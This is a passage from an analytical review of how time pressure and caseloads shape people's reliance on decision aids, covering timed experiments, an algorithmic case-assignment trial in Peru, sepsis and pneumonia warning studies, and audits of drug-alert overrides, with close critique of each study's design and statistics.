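On the other reading, an investigation would have protected some of the children in those families. The manuscript reports a false-negative rate of 2.28%, based on children removed from home within 90 days after staff had evidently screened out the report. It does not report whether the rate was higher in busy periods. Even that comparison would not settle which reading is right, because turning away more high-risk reports raises the average danger among those turned away, even if staff choose the safest of them.

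A better test would follow every high-scoring report, whether or not staff investigated it. Suppose 1,000 reports scoring 18 to 20 arrive in quiet months and 1,000 similar ones arrive in busy months, and staff investigate 770 of the first group and 700 of the second. If hospitals treat an injured child from 50 families in each group over the next year, the 70 fewer investigations did no visible harm. If the count is 50 families in the quiet months and 57 in the busy months, one more family had an injured child for every ten investigations skipped.

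Hospital records suit this test better than removals do. A removal normally requires someone to report the family again and the agency to act, and an overloaded agency may act later or less often. The agency could then appear to have missed fewer children only because it later found fewer of those it had missed.

Hurried investigations, rather than skipped ones, might also explain the extra injuries. Abuse reports could help test this, because the county investigates all of them however busy it is. If injuries also rose among families reported for abuse, screening would not be the whole explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because the intake office handles most abuse investigations itself, while regional offices handle neglect.

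## Experiments on time pressure and backlogs

The Allegheny County records could not isolate the effect of workload, but experimenters can do so by giving some people more cases or less time than others and comparing how each group uses the same kind of advice. Most of these experiments use artificial tasks that take less than an hour.

### A queue that keeps growing

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance* (Management Science), created pressure with a queue. Participants, of whom there were roughly 400 according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, recommended jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and had to choose which of eight other jokes the customer would like best. Some had help from a good algorithm, some from a worse one, and some had none.

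In the high-load version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, over five rounds of five minutes. Snyder and colleagues paid participants according to how much each customer liked the joke and how long the customer had waited, including time in the queue, so a slow decision reduced the participant's pay for every customer still in line.

Participants used the algorithm's advice more when the load was high and when the algorithm was good. Those with the good algorithm made better joke recommendations than people working alone, and those with the worse algorithm made slightly poorer ones. Because no joke is right or wrong, these results compare good and bad algorithms, not good and bad individual recommendations.

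In *Algorithm Reliance*, participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was good. They worked especially fast in the later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's advice.

Participants with a high load served more customers and got more feedback on how well the algorithm worked. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives this as the reason the effect of load grew during the session. Some of the extra reliance may therefore have come from trust built through this feedback rather than from time pressure.

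### Following wrong advice under a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) measured what people did with bad advice. They recruited 316 people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half credit for the less effective medicine, the aid scored 0.70.

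Some participants worked for 20 minutes without a timer. Others saw two countdowns, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien, though they could take longer on each alien. Some participants saw the advice immediately, and others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Matched bad advice, no timer | Matched bad advice, timer |
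|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

"Bad" recommendations here include both wrong medicines and less effective ones. When people saw the advice first, the timer raised the share of bad recommendations they matched by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). The rise was smaller when they answered before seeing the advice. In another group, whether people got advice first, advice afterwards or no advice varied randomly from one alien to the next, and the timer did not raise their rate.

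The timer also made the aid more useful. It cut scores by 15 points among people working alone but by only 3 among people who saw advice first. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often people followed correct advice, but the scores would be hard to explain unless people kept following it under pressure.

Automation bias does not explain all of the 18-point rise, since people working alone also made more mistakes under the timer. Half of the bad recommendations were for medicines that worked, and a hurried person could easily have chosen those without help. Comparing the aid's bad recommendations with the answers of people who worked alone under the same timer would show how much of the rise came from deference to the aid.

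An earlier experiment by the same researchers switched the timer on and off for the same 159 people. It found no clear rise in how often they matched bad advice (51% without the timer and 56% with it, p = 0.13). People who had worked under the timer kept up their faster pace after it was switched off. If staff also carry habits from busy days into quiet ones, comparing their decisions on busy and quiet days will understate the effect of pressure.

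### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals are harder to recruit, so experiments with them are small. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were cancerous. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds they did half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

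The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 estimates made with the aid, or 7%, a participant who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, a participant switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Harmful switches therefore outnumbered helpful ones by this measure, even though the advice reduced the average error.

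Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under pressure, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But with only 19 estimates in each condition, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

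The evidence that participants moved closer to the advice in general is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017). The aid lowered the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 points with it, but the difference between these reductions is not statistically significant. As in the alien experiment, time pressure seems to have increased both reliance on the aid and the benefit from it.

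### Why hurry can raise or lower deference

People's own judgement is less reliable when they have less time, which gives them a good reason to rely more on a decision aid. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* summarises research in which people correctly judged whether two faces matched about 60% of the time when they saw them for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time when they had two seconds or no limit.

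For a numerical estimate, we can work out how much more. Suppose a person averages their own estimate with the aid's, and the two make unrelated errors that are neither too high nor too low on average. The most accurate weight to give the aid is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{aid}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors. Under the countdown, the pathologists' unaided errors grew by about 13%, which makes $\sigma_{\text{own}}^2$ about 27% larger. Someone who had been giving the aid a weight of 0.41 should then raise it to about 0.47. In a regression by Rosbach and colleagues, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that the pathologists' greater reliance may have been a sensible adjustment to having less time, not a new bias.

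Anchoring is another possible cause. People tend to start from the first number or answer they see and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so Swaroop and colleagues expect hurried people to stop sooner, and they cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which extra time weakened the effect. Anchoring would explain why people matched bad advice more often when it appeared before they had answered. But answering first also makes people work through the problem, so the alien experiment can't show whether they matched the advice because of anchoring or because they hadn't formed their own view.

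Pressure can also make people ignore an aid, because reading and weighing advice takes time. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered once alone and again after seeing a suggestion. They followed the suggestion more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. A rushed official might therefore adopt advice that is available from the start but stick to a first impression if the advice comes later.

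The layout of the screen matters for the same reason. In the joke experiment, one click both displayed the algorithm's choice and selected it, so following the advice was quick. If staff have to open another program or read a page of text, ignoring the aid is quicker, which may partly explain why doctors dismiss so many drug alerts.

Finally, pressure may affect how well people tell good advice from bad. An earlier paper on AI advice in pathology, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that when time was short, people's own earlier estimates had less influence on how close they moved to the advice. They were less inclined to favour advice that confirmed what they already thought. This reduces one bias but also weakens a check on bad advice, since a large gap between the advice and their own estimate can be a sign that the advice is wrong.

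Becoming less selective does not always make decisions worse. For a yes-or-no decision,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,g + (1-p)(1-b)$$

where $p$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $g$ is the share of right ones that people follow, and $b$ is the share of wrong ones they follow. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice when they have time, and 90% and 60% when they do not. If the aid is right 75% of the time, hurried people are correct in 77.5% of cases instead of 75%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy falls from 70% to 65%.

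By contrast, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people searching for forbidden items did not depend more on an automated aid under time pressure. The aid's quality may also help explain this result. The aid was right 85% of the time, but people were more accurate without it, so relying on it less made sense. The researchers add that earlier studies finding more dependence had used much stronger pressure.

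### When an algorithm hands out the cases

Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried using software to reduce a backlog. Its lawyers, called analysts, decide whether firms have broken environmental rules and propose fines. They have nine months after charging a firm, can extend this by up to three months, and must drop any case that runs past the limit. In 2023 the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts and tested an algorithm that distributed cases among them.

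*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The experiment randomly assigned analysts to receive cases either from a manager, as usual, or from an algorithm. The algorithm replaced the managers' choice instead of advising them, so it was not a decision aid. The experiment also added suggested completion dates to randomly selected cases. These dates were closer to a decision aid because analysts could ignore them.

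The algorithm reduced the share of cases that analysts finished by the end of the year by 5.0 percentage points. Ferreira and Cermeño León give the starting rate as 40.4%, but their tables show this is the average across both groups. Analysts finished 44.1% of manager-assigned cases and 37.8% of algorithm-assigned cases. The 5-point estimate adjusts for differences between cases and analysts. It is fairly uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07 from a test that reshuffles the groups. The agency also cancelled 7 of the manager group's 46 case lists but only 2 of the algorithm group's 58, which may have made the groups less alike.

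The gap widened during the autumn and was largest around the turn of the year. The researchers link this to the growing backlog, but a steady difference in speed would produce the same pattern. If analysts using the algorithm's lists always finished 14% fewer cases than the manager group, the gap would grow from 1.4 percentage points when the manager group had finished 10% of its cases to more than 6 points when it had finished 44%. The widening therefore doesn't show that the algorithm worked worse as pressure grew.

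The algorithm's method helps explain the poor result. Within each economic sector, it shuffled the cases at random and divided them evenly among the analysts. It then selected the cases each analyst had time for and scheduled them. It did this 100 times, and the agency used the version with the most cases due to finish by year's end. The projected time for a case depended on its sector and complexity, not on who would handle it. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the algorithm, so some lists were drawn up before anyone knew which analyst would get them.

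Managers had more information about their staff than the algorithm did. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to have a complex one, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. The algorithm also seems to have reduced timely completion mainly for complex cases, with almost no loss on simple ones.

This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. The extra loss on complex cases is significant only at the 10% level in one analysis and is not significant in another. More experienced analysts were no more likely to finish on time once the researchers adjusted for other differences, so it is not clear that giving them the complex cases would help. Managers may have used knowledge that is not in the records, such as who writes well or copes with deadlines. They also had fewer analysts to manage than usual during the experiment,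 which may have let them match cases to analysts more carefully.

Suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, though this effect too is significant only at the 10% level. The gain appeared mainly in cases assigned by managers, but the difference between these and the cases assigned by the algorithm could be due to chance. Analysts may also have finished cases with dates by putting off the others. When the algorithm's analysts were randomly assigned to see dates on all or half of their cases, those who saw more dates did not clearly finish more cases overall. An agency that put dates on every case might therefore gain less than 4 points.

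Neither change had a detectable effect on fines or appeals. Firms appealed in about 31% of the cases observed, and the algorithm's estimated effect on that share was zero, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The estimate for fines is much less precise and is compatible with fines anywhere from about a quarter lower to half higher under the algorithm. Fines also exist only for finished cases, so the comparison suffers from selection bias.

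All the analysts worked under the same backlog, so the experiment does not measure how pressure affects deference. It shows that software for managing a backlog can slow the work down if it doesn't use what managers know about their staff. An algorithm that proposed assignments that managers could change might work better, but the agency did not test one.

### From a short task to a daily job

People who use an aid every day know different things from online participants. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, online participants were wrong in 75.5% of the cases where an AI's suggested label was wrong, compared with 66.0% for tutors (p = 0.03). In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. The size of an effect among online participants is therefore a poor guide to its size among professionals. The alien puzzles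 showed all the relevant information on the screen, while a child-protection screener may know something about a family that is not in the aid's data.

Participants in the joke experiment also learned quickly how each recommendation had turned out, which gave them a basis for trusting a good algorithm, whereas a bail judge may wait months to learn whether a defendant came to court. Long use may still change how staff treat an aid, though not necessarily by increasing their trust, and a session of 20 or 25 minutes can't measure changes over months. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed trials of such aids and recorded whether each trial accounted for effects that change with repeated exposure.

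Online participants also risk only a small payment when they make a mistake, whereas officials may face the kind of blame that Albright described in Kentucky. An official who fears having to explain an override might follow an aid more than the experiments suggest, while one who is personally responsible for the result might check its advice more carefully. None of the timed experiments described here varied who would be blamed, so they can't show which tendency is stronger under pressure.

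Time pressure in the experiment also differs from time pressure in routine work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually run short of time because they have many cases, not because a clock counts down on each one. Staff with a caseload can hurry through easy cases to save time for hard ones, stay late or leave work for the next day, but a countdown on every image removes those options.

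Even experiments with realistic material may allow too much time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students reviewed debt-collection cases, with and without an AI assistant, to judge whether a court should rule against a defendant who had not responded. They had ten minutes per case, while courts spend about four on average. The researchers note that a shorter limit could keep unaided reviewers from reading a case thoroughly, which might make the assistant more useful for finding defects. It could also reduce the time the assistant saves, because everyone would work up to the limit.

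## Hospital warnings of sepsis and pneumonia: before-and-after studies and staggered rollouts

Timed experiments can show how time pressure changes people's use of advice, but not whether an aid in daily use improves outcomes. Hospitals can provide better evidence on that because they record deaths whatever the staff decided. Missing outcomes are therefore less of a problem than in bail studies, which can observe misconduct on release only for defendants who were released.

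Much of this evidence concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills about 11 million people a year. Treatment works better when it starts early, but sepsis is hard to recognise. A warning system estimates a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record. When the risk passes a threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor, who is meant to examine the patient and, if sepsis seems likely, arrange blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

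The Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic supplied to hospitals in many countries, shows the risk of judging these systems by their advertised accuracy. According to Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, outside testers found that it missed two in three patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, gives a reason. The model's reported success rate of 87% fell to 63% when testers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These appear to be scores on the usual ranking measure of accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors were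 already worried, and a warning at that stage can't bring treatment forward.

Those results describe the original model. Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Other hospitals have built their own systems.

### Before and after in San Diego

The University of California San Diego switched on a model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments on December 7, 2022. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. An alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, and the nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The hospital sends the alert to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once.

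Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the model's launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. Nurses received fewer than two alerts a month each and left 5.9% unanswered. The share of patients with sepsis who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%.

The reported effect is larger than that fall because the researchers compared the 9.5% with a forecast of what would have happened without the alert. They fitted a model of the form

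$$y_t = \mu_t + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

to the months before the launch. Here $y_t$ is the death rate in month $t$, and $\mu_t$ is an underlying level that can drift up or down. The term $x_t$ stands for measured influences such as age, severity of illness, Covid infection, season and the number of patients in the department, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Carried forward, the model predicted a death rate of 11.4%. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 1.9 percentage points, or 17% (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5 points), which amounts to 22 lives in five months.

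More than half of those 1.9 points come from the predicted rise in deaths, not from an observed fall. A rise was plausible because the alert ran from December to April and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But the model had less than two years of data for estimating the effect of winter, and the pandemic affected both winters in that data.

The definition of sepsis may also have exaggerated the estimated effect. Boussina and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, and the alert was meant to influence both decisions. The number of patients who met the definition rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alert prompted staff to treat these roughly 110 extra patients, and all of them would have survived anyway, excluding them would raise the death rate to 10.5% and remove about half of the estimated effect.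 But winter infections could equally explain the increase, and the typical severity of illness did not change.

Along with introducing the software, the hospital spent six months preparing staff, then gave nurses frequent training and feedback. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, note that nurses may have responded well because they knew researchers were watching. Both departments adopted the alert on the same day, so there was no comparison group, although the researchers knew of no other sepsis project at the time. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong and colleagues suggest that patients at the other, a specialist referral centre, may have had other illnesses that limited the benefit of early treatment.

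Staff also completed the full set of recommended treatment steps more often, in 53.4% of cases compared with a forecast of 48.4%, but that doesn't by itself mean patients did better. In a later trial in the same two departments, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned whether each of 66 doctors received feedback from a language model on how well they had followed a similar set of steps. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it. Deaths did not differ significantly, though with only 301 patients the trial could have missed a real effect. The largest gain in compliance was in a step whose score depends heavily on how doctors document it.

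Boussina and colleagues also used the nurses' answers to study how the warning might work. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, their regression predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse said they would notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse saw no infection. But nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked most clearly infected, and doctors would have treated those patients sooner anyway.

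### Quick answers and quiet wards

The best-known result for TREWS, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, comes from a similar comparison. Over two years in five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and issued 31,591 alerts. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians entered an assessment within an hour for 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed.

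Roy Adams and colleagues then compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* reports that, after adjustment for the patients' condition, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the confirmed group (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7%.

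Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares fast and slow responses to TREWS rather than care with and without it. Staff who respond quickly to an alert may also notice a falling blood pressure sooner or be more likely to give a dose on time, especially if they have fewer patients.

Suppose TREWS has no effect. On quiet shifts, clinicians confirm 90% of alerts within three hours, and 15% of patients die. On busy shifts, they confirm 30%, and 20% of patients die because everything takes longer. With 100 patients on each kind of shift, the results are as follows.

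| | Patients from quiet shifts | Patients from busy shifts | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 90 | 30 | 19.5 | 16.3% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 10 | 70 | 15.5 | 19.4% |

The gap is 3.1 points, close to the one Adams and colleagues found, even though the software in this example saved nobody. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove the gap, because patients on quiet and busy shifts are equally ill when they arrive. Workload would need a large effect to produce the whole gap by itself, but it may not be the only cause. Clinicians may also confirm textbook cases quickly and hesitate over confusing ones, which can be harder to treat.

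Later accounts often leave out this distinction. Hadweh and colleagues write that acting on TREWS alerts within three hours reduced deaths, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, though nobody assigned patients or hospitals to groups. The result is compatible with a benefit from TREWS, but to measure that benefit, a hospital would have to compare patients whose alerts staff could see with similar patients whose alerts were hidden.

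### Hidden and visible alerts on Saudi wards

A stepped-wedge trial in five Saudi hospitals tested a warning based on a simple rule rather than a learned model. The warning fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The software applied the rule on all 45 wards from the start but kept the alerts hidden. Staff on five more wards began to see them every two months, in random order.

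On those wards, the alert appeared in the patient's record and on a device that the nurse in charge carried. The nurse was meant to acknowledge it within 15 minutes and a doctor within 30. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, describe training before each launch and live dashboards that showed managers how fast their wards responded. The trial tested the alert together with this training and monitoring, so a hospital that installed only the software might see less benefit.

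*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 60,055 patients admitted between October 2019 and July 2021. Staff responded to the alerts. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. For tests of lactate, a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%.

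The results for deaths are harder to interpret. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days of admission, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. But after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.93).

Both results can be right, because most patients with hidden alerts came early in the trial and most with visible alerts came later, during the pandemic. Suppose 2.9% of patients with hidden alerts die in the early months and 3.9% in the later ones, while the rates with visible alerts are 2.5% and 3.3%. Visible alerts then cut deaths by about 15% in both periods. But if four fifths of the hidden-alert patients come early and four fifths of the visible-alert patients come late, the overall death rate is 3.1% in both groups.

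The patients did change in this direction. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises the trial, reports that 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had Covid on admission, compared with 5.2% on the other wards, and that 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 15.8%. Some adjustment was necessary, but the result now depends on it, and the evidence for what would have happened without alerts in the last months comes from the few wards still waiting for them.

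In their published plan, the researchers treat differences between periods within a ward as random variation, whereas the usual stepped-wedge model estimates a separate effect for every period. They also add terms for the hospital and for wards set aside for Covid patients. Treating periods as random can leave part of a general trend in the estimate of the alert's effect. The alert would then look less useful than it was if survival was worsening for other reasons, and more useful if care was improving.

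The estimated benefit is also surprisingly large, at one death fewer for every 206 patients screened. Only 14.6% of those patients triggered an alert, so if only they benefited, the alerts prevented about 3.3 deaths per 100 alerted patients. In the hospitals' earlier records, about 8.2 in 100 such patients died, so this would be a 40% cut. That seems a lot to expect when 8 more patients in 100 received fluids promptly and 9 more in 100 started a new antibiotic at some point in their stay. Perhaps the alerts also sped up treatment that other patients would have received anyway.

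The same adjusted analysis found harms:

| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New kidney replacement treatment, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |

More antibiotic use could explain the increase in *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. However, infections with drug-resistant bacteria became less common, and fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. Anyone who accepts the adjusted results as proof of fewer deaths should take the harms in those results equally seriously.

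Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 20 counted as a survivor. This could have favoured the alert, because patients on wards with visible alerts had slightly shorter stays. But the difference was only a few hours, so it probably didn't shift many deaths from hospital to after discharge.

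Nurses acknowledged 73% of alerts in the visible group. They also acknowledged 12% in the hidden group, apparently because some patients moved between wards or were still in hospital when their ward switched. This contamination would normally make the alert look less effective than it was.

### Pneumonia care in sixteen hospitals

Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group, introduced a pneumonia decision aid called ePNa in 16 emergency departments. ePNa collects a patient's data and advises on whether the patient has pneumonia, which antibiotic to give, and whether to treat the patient at home, on a ward or in intensive care. *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022) reports outcomes for 6,848 patients.

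Intermountain launched ePNa in six groups of neighbouring hospitals, two months apart, between December 2017 and November 2018. Despite the paper's title, this was a staggered rollout whose order was not randomised. An earlier study had found fewer deaths at hospitals with ePNa, and Intermountain had promised that the comparison hospitals in that study would get ePNa next.

Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% of patients to 4.8%, far more than in any of the sepsis studies. But patients after the launch were younger, with a median age of 63 instead of 68, and fewer had heart or kidney disease. According to the researchers' model, these differences alone would have lowered deaths from 7.8% to 6.4%. That leaves 2.4 points of the 3.8-point drop unexplained. In the main analysis, the odds of death were 38% lower after the launch (odds ratio 0.62, 95% interval 0.49 to 0.79).

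The analysis is weakest in how it handles calendar time. Dean and colleagues write that they adjusted for the scheduled launch date, but the published model has terms only for before or after launch, winter or summer, and the patient's condition, not for the passing months. There were too few deaths to model a gradual trend, but they tried to allow for one by shortening the comparison to the six months on either side of each launch. The odds ratio hardly changed (0.64), which makes a slow decline in deaths a less likely explanation for the result.

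One result suggests that practice was changing for reasons other than ePNa. The share of patients treated at home rose from 29% to 47%, as the researchers had hoped. It rose from 49% to 67% among patients for whom ePNa would recommend home treatment, but also from 15% to 24% among those for whom it would recommend a ward. If doctors had been following ePNa more closely, the share treated at home in this second group would have fallen. Dean reviewed the notes of 52 patients sent home against the recommendation and found that the doctor had used ePNa for only 10 of them, and that 20 had reportedly refused admission.

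The changes in treatment were also modest. Among patients admitted to hospital, the share who received the recommended antibiotics rose from 79.5% to 87.9%, and the average wait for a first dose fell by less than nine minutes. Doctors used ePNa for 67% of eligible patients overall, but for only 36% in the smaller rural hospitals. If ePNa caused the fall in deaths, deaths should have fallen more where doctors used it more. Checking this would be a useful further test.

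Sending more people home could have done harm. Among those treated at home, deaths rose from 1.4% to 2.0% and later hospital admissions from 5.2% to 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment, but the data are also compatible with a doubling of the odds of death in this group.

| | Comparison | Death rates | Adjusted result | Who or what decided who got the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
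| COMPOSER | After and before launch | 9.5% and 10.3% | 1.9 points lower | One launch date |
| Saudi wards | Alerts visible and hidden | 3.2% and 3.1% | Risk 15% lower | A lottery for the order of wards |
| ePNa | After and before each launch | 4.8% and 8.6% | Odds 38% lower | Managers' order of hospitals |

The Saudi trial has the strongest design of the three, but its raw death rates show no benefit. A pandemic came halfway through, and random assignment could not remove its effect on the comparison. Such events are less likely to distort a trial in which half the hospitals get the aid while the other half go without over the same period. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) used this design to test antibiotic prompts, assigning 29 American hospitals to the prompts and 30 to usual practice.

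### Other trials, and what they record about workload

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (95% interval 9% to 29%). The review was not limited to randomised trials. If deaths from sepsis were falling anyway, adding more before-and-after studies would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for that trend.

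Randomised trials of related warnings have had mixed results. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a trial of a system called CONCERN, in which deaths among ward patients fell by 35.6%, and a 12-month stepped-wedge trial of a digital early-warning score that changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. The warnings, patients and usual care all differed, so neither trial shows whether warnings work in general. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly uneven results across 15 randomised trials of tools that predict risk or recommend treatment.

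An alert's effect on response time is easier to detect than its effect on deaths. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai emergency department. When staff had a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. At three hours the difference was 5.5 percentage points, so part of the one-hour gain came from patients who would have received antibiotics within three hours anyway. How much the earlier treatment matters depends on how ill the patients are.

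Overload can also change the warnings. Amusa and colleagues cite a study in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the pandemic and the hospital temporarily switched the model off. An evaluation that left out those months would measure only how the aid performs when staff have time for it.

The San Diego study is unusual in adjusting for crowding, but it measured crowding by the number of emergency patients per month. A month with an average number of patients can include nights when two nurses are off sick and the waiting room is full. The TREWS system recorded how long clinicians took to answer each alert, which is a much more relevant measure. If hospitals also logged the number of patients per nurse at that moment, researchers could compare fast and slow answers given under the same workload and test how much of the 3.3-point gap in deaths remains.

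## Drug-safety alerts: what audits of overrides found

For decades, prescribing software has warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies and wrong doses, so hospitals have much longer records of overrides for these alerts than for sepsis warnings. Drug alerts are also far more frequent. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians in New York health centres in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. A typical clinician received almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, plus more than 4,000 reminders about matters such as vaccines and screening.

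### From the order to the log

When a doctor enters an order, the software compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines, age and sometimes kidney function. If it finds a match in its database of known risks, it usually halts the order and shows an alert. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. The system logs the drug, the type of alert, the response and any reason given.

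Many drug allergy alerts match the order only loosely to the patient's recorded allergy. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. The hospital's software also warns about related drugs, so an order for codeine triggers an alert if the patient has a recorded allergy to morphine. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the same drug that appeared in the allergy record.

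Some systems display the warning beside the order without requiring a response, so the log doesn't show whether the doctor overrode it and researchers have to infer this. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, did so for 102,887 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. In general, they counted an override if the doctor completed the order without making the change the alert called for, which gave a rate of 63.8%. This rule agreed with clinicians' reading of a sample of records 95% of the time. But a doctor can drop an order when the alert appears and enter it again later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many did, and it counts an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

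### Judging a sample of overrides

Auditors usually count the overrides, then give a sample to pharmacists or doctors, who check each one against the patient's record and decide whether it was appropriate under criteria written in advance. An override might be appropriate, for example, because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

Three older American audits show how widely the results vary:

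| | Alerts that staff overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 52.6% | 53% |
| A 793-bed teaching hospital | 73.3% | about 60% |
| Six intensive care units, 2016–17 | 88.5% | 81.6% |

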